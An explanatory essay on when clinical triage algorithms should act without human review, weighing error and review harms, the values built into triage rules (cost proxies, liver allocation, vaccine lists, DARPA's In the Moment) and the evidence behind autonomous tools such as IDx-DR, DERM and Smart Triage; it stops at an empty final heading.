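| System | Can staff reverse it? | Time for review | Does an error show itself? | Worst likely harm |
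|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Yes, by ignoring it | Minutes to hours | A missed case shows only as the patient worsens | Death |
| UpDoc | The next dose, but not the last one | Days for an increase | Usually, in later glucose readings | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| GP booking tool | The booking, but not the lost time | Minutes to hours | Often not until the patient deteriorates | Death from a missed emergency |
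| Agent managing treatment | Single changes, but perhaps not their combined effect | Days to weeks | Only if someone tracks tests and symptoms | Death or lasting injury |

Whether a clinician is available depends more on the place than on the software. A booking tool can pass doubtful cases to a duty GP in a practice that has one, but not in a village without a clinic. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* adds uncertainty and sensitivity to equity as reasons for closer review, and reserves its lowest tier for tasks that physicians should never delegate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends placing human oversight before a severe or irreversible action instead of adding a nominal check at the end.

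### When reviewing every case pays

These criteria can be combined into a rough calculation. If an algorithm is wrong in a share e of cases and an uncorrected error does harm h, letting it act alone causes an average harm of e·h per patient.

A reviewer who corrects a share c of the errors reduces this to e·(1 − c)·h. But review also does harm. In a share f of all cases the reviewer overrules a correct decision, with harm k each time, and waiting for review does an average harm d to each patient. Review is worthwhile when the total is lower with it than without it:

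e·(1 − c)·h + f·k + d < e·h

This simplifies to:

**e·c·h > f·k + d**

Severity raises h. So does an error that stays hidden, because nobody corrects it later. Urgency and a shortage of reviewers raise d.

Suppose an algorithm errs in 1% of cases (e = 0.01) and each uncorrected error does 100 units of harm. Reviewers wrongly overrule it in 2% of cases (f = 0.02), which does 5 units of harm each time, and the delay from review does 0.1 units of harm per patient. If reviewers catch 30% of the algorithm's errors, review prevents 0.30 units of harm per patient and causes 0.20, so it is worth doing. If they catch only 15%, review prevents just 0.15 units, less than it causes, so the algorithm should act alone.

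| Per 1,000 patients | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors corrected, on average | 3 | 1.5 |
| Harm prevented | 300 | 150 |
| Harm from 20 wrong overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Harm from delay | 100 | 100 |
| Net effect of review | 100 less harm | 50 more harm |

The break-even catch rate is 20%. Reviewers' catch rate depends heavily on how the review is designed, and a hospital that doesn't know it can't tell whether its reviewers are helping. Counting overrides is not enough to find out. In a study of Dexcom Smart Basal, another insulin-dosing product, clinicians accepted 96.5% of 401 recommendations unchanged, according to Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*. They changed about 14, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one.

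Better software also weakens the case for review. If the error rate in the example fell to 0.5%, reviewers who caught 30% of errors would prevent only 0.15 units of harm per patient. A viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA predicts that AI alone will probably do better at cognitive medical tasks than doctors working with AI, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reported. Two of its authors, the chief executive of an AI health company and a venture capitalist, have a financial interest in that outcome. The prediction could still be right, but a hospital should measure e, c and f for its own task before acting on it.

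Clinicians can also review only some of the cases. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting an algorithm act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest. Suppose the algorithm can pick out 100 doubtful cases among the 1,000, and these contain 5.5 of its 10 errors on average. At a catch rate of 30%, reviewing only those 100 prevents 165 units of harm and causes 20, a net gain of 145. Reviewing all 1,000 gives a net gain of 100 and takes ten times the work. However, clinicians won't review the errors that the algorithm makes confidently.

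### What the calculation leaves out

The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients speak little English and account for half of the errors. Their error rate is 10%, so even with a catch rate of 15%, review prevents 1.5 units of harm per patient in this group, more than the 0.20 it causes. The practice would have stopped review for these patients if it had relied on the average for all patients. Calculating the result for each group helps, but someone still has to decide how much extra harm to one group is acceptable in exchange for a benefit to everyone else.

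Rare disasters are another problem. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 leads to a harm of 100,000, such as an agent cancelling a hospital's urgent appointments. These disasters would add as much average harm as all the ordinary errors together, yet even a test on 10,000 patients would probably miss them. If reviewers also caught 15% of the disasters, the benefit of review would double to 0.30 and review would be worthwhile again. An average also treats one catastrophe as equivalent to many small harms, and a hospital may reasonably reject that equivalence.

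The formula also leaves out the clinician's time. At four minutes each, reviewing 1,000 forms takes about 67 hours, which nurses might better spend on other work. But regular review may help them maintain their triage skills. There may also be ethical reasons to reserve a decision for a person, regardless of the formula's result.

In a survey of 1,185 patients reported in TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?*, 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply for logistical matters such as scheduling, but 63.1% were willing to wait for a clinician's reply to a medical question. A GP booking tool falls into both categories. The patient may think she is arranging an appointment when the software is judging how urgent her symptoms are.

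### Where no clinician is available

The case for approving an algorithm's decisions automatically is strongest where nobody is available to review them. If a clinic has no one who can read chest X-rays, a rule requiring human review would keep the software out and leave patients with no reading. Brown and Yamoah cite a study at three Zambian health facilities in which AI matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays where tuberculosis was common. Instead of having clinicians review each decision, advocates of this position would have the state test and certify the software before clinics could use it.

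The formula still applies when the reviewer is far away. Suppose that waiting for a radiologist raises d from 0.1 to 1. Review then causes 1.1 units of harm per patient and, at a catch rate of 30%, prevents only 0.30. But places that lack reviewers often lack ambulances and hospitals too, so an uncorrected error does more harm there. If h rises from 100 to 500, review prevents 1.5 units and is worthwhile again. A shortage of clinicians therefore strengthens the case for delegation but also makes delegation more dangerous. Liu and Liu accept that restricting autonomy can cause harm where there is no clinician-run alternative, but they do not think scarcity justifies unrestricted autonomy.

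The main objection is that poor people would get machine-only care while richer people kept their doctors. Rajiva Gupta, a consultant physician near Delhi, warns against this happening in India in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Gupta would automate low-risk administration first and extend automation to clinical tasks only after testing on Indian patients. Accurate X-ray readings also do little for patients who cannot get the drugs they need. Gupta mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

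Brown and Yamoah give two current examples of machine-only care. Patients screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania are not told that software has read their X-rays, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. In Ghana, a chatbot may be some patients' main source of advice on whether to seek care. Making such arrangements permanent could also weaken the pressure on governments to train clinicians, since the software would make the shortage less visible.

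This objection is a good reason to attach conditions to a useful test, but not to withhold it from someone who has no other. Clinics should tell patients that software made the decision and give them a way to reach a person, even if that person is in another city and takes several days to reply. The permission should also expire on a fixed date, so that the health service has to show again that no clinician is available. That claim needs closer scrutiny in richer countries. A US county without a cardiologist may still be able to reach one by telephone, in which case the obstacle is that nobody is paying for the review.

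## Choosing whose values a triage algorithm applies

The formula for deciding when human review is worthwhile weighs harm equally whoever suffers it, which is already an ethical choice, and triage requires more such choices. When several patients need the same bed, medical data can show how likely each one is to survive, but not who should have the bed. Somebody has to decide whether to save as many lives as possible, save as many years of life as possible, give the bed to whoever is worst off, or draw lots.

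Different parts of medicine already prioritize patients by different rules. Emergency departments mostly go by need. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that gives top priority to patients who would die without immediate treatment. For disasters, however, *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* defines triage as using limited staff and equipment for the greatest overall survival, which can mean passing over a patient who would occupy a surgical team for hours and probably die anyway.

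### One bed and three patients

Suppose three invented patients need the last intensive care bed.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with it | Further years of life if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 25 | 70% | 90% | 55 |
| B, aged 61 | 30% | 80% | 20 |
| C, aged 80 | 5% | 35% | 7 |

To save the most lives, the hospital compares how much a bed would raise each patient's chance of survival. To save the most life-years, it multiplies that increase by the years the patient can expect to live. To prioritize need, it considers only each patient's chance of survival without the bed.

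| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | B (+50 points) | C (+30 points) | A (+20 points) |
| Most life-years | A (11 years) | B (10 years) | C (2.1 years) |
| Greatest need | C (5% without the bed) | B (30%) | A (70%) |
| Equal chances | By lot, 1 in 3 each | By lot | By lot |

Each patient comes first under one of the rules, although the medical facts stay the same. The life-years rule reflects the idea that a 25-year-old has the most to lose, but it also counts against people whose life expectancy is short because they are poor or disabled. Counting lives avoids that but treats 7 more years as equal to 55. Going by need protects the sickest patient, who here will probably die even with the bed. A lottery gives all three an equal chance but saves only 0.33 lives on average, compared with 0.5 if B gets the bed.

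The estimates matter as well as the rule. If B could expect 23 more years instead of 20, she would overtake A on life-years.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A rule like "maximise life-years" usually follows from choices that look technical, such as what the software predicts, how far ahead the predictions extend and which facts are left out. Developers rarely write the rule into the program explicitly.

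US health systems use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, and patients in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

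The developers had used patients' healthcare costs to estimate their need for care. But *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that spending also depends on access to care. Black patients' lower costs probably reflected poorer access, not better health. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients in the programme with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share of places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

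An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compares possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and the number of chronic conditions, before a developer chooses one. The method worked on the records of only 1,024 patients, so a hospital could run such a check. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre, and that Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

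The same mistake is easy to make in a GP practice. A booking tool trained to predict emergency admissions will underrate the needs of patients who tend to avoid hospitals, however ill they are.

### Counting only five years

Britain's system for sharing out donor livers shows how much can depend on the time horizon. Allen, Taylor and colleagues write in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. A national ranking replaced this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists its aims as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The ranking score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info.

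The score is an estimate of how long a patient would live with the transplant minus how long they would live without it, counting only the next five years. The limit has a practical basis, since predictions further ahead are less reliable, but it excludes most of what a young patient stands to gain. The same limit would reorder the life-years ranking for the intensive care bed. If survivors all live at least five years, B gains 2.5 years, C gains 1.5 and A, the 25-year-old, gains 1.0, so A drops from first place to last.

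In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from a Scottish transplant unit. Liver disease was about equally severe in patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49. The score predicted about 1,600 days of life after a transplant for both groups, out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger group. The older patients' median benefit was nearly twice that of the younger patients.

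Defenders of the scheme can point to its results. Attia and colleagues report that after it began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across the age range. Younger patients had also waited longer under the old system, as agediscrimination.info acknowledges. Giving livers to the people who would die soonest is a respectable policy, but it is closer to allocating by need than to maximising life-years, which was the scheme's aim.

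### Leaving out the residents

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used a scoring formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) were on the list, though many residents were treating Covid patients. The formula gave points for age and for the infection rate in a person's job and department. Most residents are young, and because they rotate between departments, they had no fixed department to enter. The residents protested, and Stanford apologised and changed the plan.

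The list came from a set of fixed rules with no machine learning, though managers at first blamed a complex algorithm. The rules were readable, but they still failed because of how they applied to one group of staff. Counting the people on the list by type of job was enough to expose the fault. A practice can check a booking tool the same way, by running it on last month's forms and counting who would have waited longest.

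### Matching an algorithm to a trusted medic

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tried to build human judgement into the software. When it announced its In the Moment programme, DARPA (2022) said it wanted algorithms that match trusted human decision-makers in fields where experts do not agree on a right answer. Battlefield triage was the first test. Researchers measure how a medic tends to choose between patients, then adjust the software to choose the same way.

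*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) built triage scenarios around attributes drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. These attributes include fairness, risk aversion, and "moral desert", or how far a patient's own conduct should count. In *ALIGN* (2025), a model set to high moral desert chooses to treat a person who tried to stop a thief first, even though the thief is more badly injured. In one company's version, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the medic's profile.

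Medics seem to prefer software that resembles them. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues showed 64 military medical staff the decisions of software matched to them, software set against them, and an unadjusted baseline. When forced to choose between the matched software and the baseline, the staff delegated to the matched software 85% of the time, meeting the programme's target. But alignment correlated with trust at only about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

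Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, found a similar preference among 263 civilians with no medical training. When the software's choices matched a participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating nearly doubled. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the software, which suggests that they reinforced trust more than they created it. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials in which medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes the set-up but gives no results.

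All these experiments measure whether people like the software's decisions, not whether patients fare better. The attributes that McVay and colleagues measured include how far a medic favours their own unit and patients who are not to blame for the situation. A medic biased towards their own unit will be pleased with software that shares the bias, so liking the decisions is weak evidence that they are good. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. When two soldiers have equal injuries, medical reasons cannot settle who is treated first, but a lottery could do so without favouritism.

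Safe delegation also requires more than shared values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people deciding whether to delegate must weigh an AI's values together with its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Software that has a medic's priorities but misjudges who is bleeding will still choose the wrong patient. This matters more when there is less supervision. According to Kitware, the programme has aimed since April 2025 at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody supervises the decision.

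### A drone that leaves the ranking to the medic

In ATRACT, a British university project, a drone films casualties while sensors on their bodies transmit heart rate, breathing and movement, and software estimates how badly each person is hurt. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's ethics framework, under which a medic makes every decision about priority and treatment. The developers complete a short compliance checklist and then a longer questionnaire in which they must record their ethical reasoning.

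Lee and colleagues worry about mission drift, since a drone that can find wounded soldiers could also find targets. They also worry that an enemy could imitate a commander's voice and redirect the drone, and they suggest casualty priority rules that no order can override. Whoever writes those rules would be making the ethical choice that the framework assigns to the medic.

The technology is at an early stage and a long way from ranking the wounded. In *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), healthy cadets acted out six behaviours, including limping, collapsing and holding an injured arm or head. The best versions of the software were right 85.7% of the time. That is six out of seven, and nearly all the other scores are also multiples of a seventh, so the test set was probably tiny. The errors involved arm and head injuries. The cadets' heart and breathing data were too healthy to be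 realistic, so the team altered some of the data to resemble readings from intensive care patients.

Even with a medic in charge, the software influences who gets help, because a medic under fire may never check a casualty whom the drone missed or rated as lightly hurt. Lee and colleagues give the example of a drone trained mostly on images of light-skinned soldiers, which might fail to detect injuries on darker skin.

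### Whether a person should choose

The best reason to keep a person in charge is that no rule covers every case. Suppose the doctor on duty knows that a second intensive care bed will be free in two hours, and that patient B can safely wait that long but patient C cannot. The doctor can give C the first bed and B the second. Software that ranks patients by their gain in survival would give B the first bed, and C might die, unless someone had programmed it to account for upcoming discharges.

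People may also feel that a human should consider a patient's case before the patient is denied a bed. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray, who found in 2018 that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. This preference doesn't prove that machine decisions are wrong, but a health service that ignores it asks patients to accept something many of them find disrespectful.

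A doctor can tell C's family why she did not get the bed, listen to them, and reconsider if they mention something new. Software can list the factors in a score, but a person has to defend the choice of factors. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses in Shanghai. One nurse said the problem was not distrust of AI but not knowing how it reached its judgements.

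Human triage, however, depends on who is working. In the Moment exists because experienced medics disagree. One medic might treat an injured attacker after the victim, while another might not. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* notes that staff may have no guidelines for choosing between two patients at the same level of severity, which leaves room for personal bias. Nurses in Shanghai who had used triage software thought it reduced differences due to experience and fatigue, though Mao and colleagues recorded opinions and did not measure errors. Triage nurses there have three to five minutes per patient, so they may not have time to give each one the careful consideration that people want from a human.

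People can also debate explicit rules in public. Critics of the liver score could point to a five-year limit in the formula, but they would have struggled to find a pattern in the separate judgements of every transplant centre. An explicit rule can still be unfair. One respondent quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said that the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, mispredicts deaths in a way that would divert resources from Black patients. Researchers could discover this because the score was explicit, whereas a doctor's unspoken preference is much harder to audit.

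### Setting the rule and applying it

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for explicit rules is mainly about choosing the rule, and the case for discretion is mainly about applying it to a patient. A health service can decide publicly in advance whether intensive care beds should go to the patients who would gain most or those in greatest need, and still let clinicians depart from that rule when they can record a reason the service did not foresee. If the same reason keeps recurring, the service needs to change the rule.

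In outline, an advisory group writes the liver scheme's allocation policy, and a separate group approves it and reviews it every year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score. Patients who fall outside the standard criteria for joining the waiting list can have an appeal made on their behalf. In *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*, Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted 149 such appeals between 2011 and 2020. If software is instead matched to an individual medic, the rule changes with the medic.

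Autonomous software can escalate unusual patients only if someone thought to ask about the feature that makes them unusual. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of rare, irreversible choices, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, but a weaker reason to have a person order a routine queue, where software can apply a public rule and a clinician can handle the exceptions.

Often nobody sets the rule openly. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, use the term "unclaimed decision" for an important choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that no one takes responsibility for justifying to the public. For example, software that sorts referrals can change who sees a specialist first without diagnosing anyone. A regulator may check the software's accuracy and a hospital committee may approve its use, yet neither has to defend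 the software's definition of "urgent". Somebody must also take responsibility for the patients who lose out, and those patients need a way to challenge the result.

Liu and Liu propose three minimum conditions. People affected by the software must be able to find out that it is in use, they must have a say before the institution sets its purpose and limits, and a named person outside the team that runs it must be able to trigger a review. They add five questions, which cover the software's purpose, who benefits and who bears the burdens, whom it excludes, whether people can avoid or challenge it, and whether its approval is still justified. A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a GP booking tool that works only in English would fail on exclusion, even if it were highly accurate.

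A small practice could consult its existing patient group and interview patients the group under-represents. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) notes that a patient who arrives unconscious cannot consent to anything. This makes consulting people beforehand especially important in emergency care.

Nobody has yet tested whether Liu and Liu's proposals lead to better decisions, and Liu and Liu accept that the requirements could delay useful software. Consultation could also produce a rule that is unfair to a minority, since it would not harm most patients. Liu and Liu therefore hold that majority support cannot override protections against discrimination. They cite two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who met for five days, that put accuracy ahead of explainability in the healthcare scenarios they considered. Thirty-six people are too few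 to represent a country, but the juries show that members of the public can weigh such trade-offs when they have the time.

Patients are more likely to be able to judge a triage algorithm's values from examples than from formulas. Few could say whether a five-year horizon is appropriate, but most could look at patients A, B and C in the order the software would rank them and say whether the 25-year-old should come last.

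## Testing whether an algorithm is safe to act alone

Once a health service has decided which patients a triage algorithm should put first, it has to find out how often the algorithm ranks patients wrongly. Testers usually start with past records, move on to simulated cases, run the software silently alongside clinicians, and finish with a prospective trial that tracks patients' outcomes. Only the trial exposes patients to the algorithm's decisions, so it makes sense to find as many faults as possible first.

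### What each test can miss

Past records are plentiful and cost little to use, so the developer runs the algorithm on thousands of old cases and compares its ratings with what the patients turned out to have. But those records depend on what clinicians asked. If a doctor suspected a heart attack in the 61-year-old woman with the aching back, her notes will mention breathlessness because the doctor asked about it, and her online form might not. Records also lack a diagnosis for patients who were never investigated. If a GP missed her heart attack and she never went to hospital, she counts as healthy, and an algorithm that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

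Testers simulate cases by writing short descriptions of patients, called vignettes, or by having an actor or a second AI play the patient. They can include emergencies that rarely appear in records, and they can change one detail at a time to see whether the advice changes. But whoever writes a vignette already knows the answer and tends to include only the facts that matter, whereas real patients forget things and bring up unrelated complaints first.

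In silent running, the software processes live requests, but staff do not see its output and treat patients as usual. This exposes practical faults, such as a form that cuts off long answers, and shows how the algorithm performs on the practice's own patients. It cannot show how people respond to the software's decisions. A patient told to wait a week might go to an emergency department anyway, or feel reassured and ignore worsening pain. Testers also have to follow up patients whom both the software and the nurse rated as non-urgent, because comparing the two ratings does not reveal mistakes that both made.

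A prospective trial lets the algorithm act for some patients and compares their outcomes with those of patients under usual care, ideally by assigning patients or practices at random. For triage, the outcomes that matter are deaths, emergency admissions and late diagnoses. No other test measures whether patients end up better off, but a trial can miss rare or slow harms, and its result applies only to the software version tested.

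All four tests need more patients than people usually expect. A tester who sees no errors in n cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. To show that software misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a tester therefore needs about 300 emergencies with no misses. In a practice where 5% of requests are emergencies, that means following about 6,000 requests.

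### The first autonomous diagnosis

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It checks photographs taken by staff in ordinary clinics for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The trial that supported the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The device detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for about 90% of those without it.

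A later randomised trial, ACCESS, examined whether the device gets more people tested, in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Neither trial measured whether people kept their sight. The disease usually develops slowly, though, so a repeat examination can often catch what the first one missed.

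### How DERM sorts skin lesions

The evidence on DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is much fuller than that on any GP booking tool. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how DERM works. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.) A GP refers a patient to the urgent skin cancer pathway, which aims to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies it as one of three skin cancers, one of two kinds of pre-cancer, an atypical mole or a benign lesion, and picks the most serious category if several fit.

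If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on when to seek help again. An NHS dermatologist reviews any lesion it labels cancer or pre-cancer. DERM therefore acts alone only when it clears a patient, which is when a mistake can do the most harm. Its algorithm does not update itself.

*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the independent assessment behind NICE's guidance. The researchers analysed records that the company supplied from hospitals in Birmingham and London. Two earlier trials, DERM-003 and DERM-005, compared the software with dermatologists.

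| | DERM: sensitivity | DERM: specificity | Dermatologists: sensitivity | Dermatologists: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (dermatologists saw patients in person) | 96.0% | 45.0% | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 (dermatologists saw photographs) | 94.0% | 73.3% | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Walton and colleagues | 96.1% | 65.4% | Not compared | Not compared |

In the company's own NHS data, DERM's sensitivity was 97%. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither trial was designed to show that the two are equivalent. In DERM-005, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity was 84.7% to 98.1%.

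Several things could make DERM look better than it is. The studies left out between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions, including some under hair, tattoos or nails, which are harder to read. Walton and colleagues point out that when a dermatologist judged a lesion harmless, usually nobody biopsied it, so some cancers may have counted as correct discharges. The trials used older versions of the software than the one now in service. No study followed patients long enough to see whether a missed cancer spread or killed anyone.

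### A 94% score for clearing everyone

Negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right, is as easy to overrate for skin cancer as for GP triage. NICE reports that only 6% of urgent skin referrals are cancer, so of 5,000 referred patients, about 300 have cancer and 4,700 do not. The table compares DERM, using the company's figure of 97% for sensitivity, with two imaginary programs that are much worse at finding cancer. All three have the specificity that Walton and colleagues found.

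| | Cancers missed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| DERM (97% sensitivity) | 9 | 99.7% |
| Weaker program (70%) | 90 | 97.2% |
| Program that misses half of cancers (50%) | 150 | 95.3% |
| Clearing everyone without looking | 300 | 94.0% |

A program that misses half of all cancers still scores above 95%, so the number of missed cancers is a much better way to compare programs. That number depends heavily on the sensitivity estimate. At the 96.1% sensitivity that Walton and colleagues found, DERM would miss about 12 cancers instead of 9, and at the low end of the DERM-005 range it would miss 46.

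In the hospital records, DERM would have discharged 52.3% of lesions, and 0.8% of all lesions would have been wrongly discharged. That gives a negative predictive value of about 98.5%, which is lower than in the example because more of the lesions in the records needed a referral, about 18%. Discharging every lesion would have been right only 82% of the time. A hospital that compared the 98.5% with another product's 99.7% without accounting for referral rates could easily buy the worse product.

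It also matters which cancers the software misses. Most of the wrongly discharged lesions were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. Melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, which are more dangerous, made up about 0.2% of all lesions, or 10 in 5,000. The fair comparison is with the number of cancers dermatologists would miss among the same patients. If the DERM-005 figures are right, DERM would miss about 18 of the 300 cancers and dermatologists reading photographs about 9. DERM-003 suggests that DERM would miss 12 and dermatologists seeing patients in person about 19.

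### NICE's conditional approval

NICE's committee first recommended more research on DERM. Its final guidance, in May 2025, instead allows NHS services to use DERM for three years while the company that makes it gathers evidence. NICE will then decide whether to recommend it for routine use. Services must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin.

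The condition on skin colour reflects a lack of evidence. DERM-003 included no patients with black skin, and in DERM-005 they made up 1%. Another study, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on darker skin. One was a cancer and two were pre-cancers. DERM correctly referred all three, but a program that caught only half of such lesions would have a one in eight chance of doing the same. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions in this group, so more than half of these patients would still have needed to see a dermatologist. The company has since reported more data with no missed cancers, but NICE still considers the numbers too small.

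For other patients, human review is optional. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second reading of the lesions it clears could raise sensitivity to about 98%. Among 300 cancers, DERM alone would miss 15, and second readers would catch 9 of those (60%). But second readings take a lot of specialist time. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, and none of the overturned lesions that doctors then biopsied was malignant.

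NHS England advises hospitals to obtain patients' consent and to consider starting with a second reading. A hospital can move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence" in how it has set up DERM, except for patients with black or brown skin, who should have a second reading throughout the three years. NHS England does not specify an error rate or number of cases for local confidence. A hospital could more easily become confident that the photographs are sharp and the letters go out than that DERM is accurate, because its own results would provide little evidence of accuracy. A hospital with 1,000 eligible referrals a year would see about 60 cancers. It would expect to miss about two at a sensitivity of 97% and about four at 94%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

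NICE also doubts whether DERM will free as much specialist time as its supporters hope, since some of the patients it removes from the urgent queue will join the routine one.

### Smart Triage and the measurement of waits

Rapid Health's Smart Triage acts alone on a much wider range of patients. It asks people about their symptoms, judges how urgent they are and lets them book an appointment. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reported an evaluation at one practice in New Malden, near London, between October 2023 and February 2024. Waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to 3. The share of patients given same-day appointments fell from 62% to 19%, and the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement. Smart Triage has since become available to more than one million patients through the NHS App, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's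 *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*.

Shorter waits benefit patients, but they don't measure missed illness. Suppose 1,000 patients contact the practice and 50 need care that day. The old system would have given 620 patients a same-day appointment, and the new one gives 190. The software may have put all 50 urgent patients among the 190, or it may have included only 40 and booked the other 10 for next week. Waits, phone calls and same-day bookings would be the same either way. Under-triage even helps improve these figures, because each time the software wrongly rates an urgent patient as routine, it frees a same-day slot.

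The evaluation also found that 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment. That is closer to a health outcome, but it could still miss serious illness, because a patient who ends up in intensive care doesn't book a repeat appointment with the GP. Patients who can choose a slot typically pick one three to seven days ahead, and an untreated heart attack or sepsis can kill in that time. To measure missed illness, evaluators would have to follow the patients the software allowed to wait, count how many died or needed emergency care in the next few weeks, and compare that number with the number for similar patients under the old system.

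Nobody seems to have tested whether any AI triage tool is safe to act alone in general practice. Alamoudi's *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used real patient data, all from hospitals or emergency departments, and the three in primary care used vignettes or interviews. Meanwhile, online requests to English practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, though AI does not sort all of them.

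The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds research for the NHS, is paying for a rapid evaluation of AI triage that should finish by the end of January 2027. The protocol, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), covers how practices use these tools, who benefits or loses out, what safety concerns arise, and how the NHS should monitor the tools. The evaluation relies largely on interviews, workshops and published research, so it will probably explain how to count missed emergencies but not count them itself. Shaw and colleagues also write that final decisions in AI triage currently remain subject to human review, which is hard to reconcile with a practice where software allocated 91% of appointments by itself.

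Two other NIHR-funded studies will measure more, but neither is designed mainly to find missed illness. ISRCTN's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, a trial registration, describes a study of a different tool, PATCHS. The study will compare trends before and after the tool's introduction to see whether staff deal faster with requests that they themselves class as urgent, so it would not count urgent requests that staff also misjudged. A project led by the University of Oxford will test a third tool, from Visiba, at a group of practices in East Sussex until August 2027. It will measure same-day waits, continuity of care and value for money.

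### Language models on simulated patients

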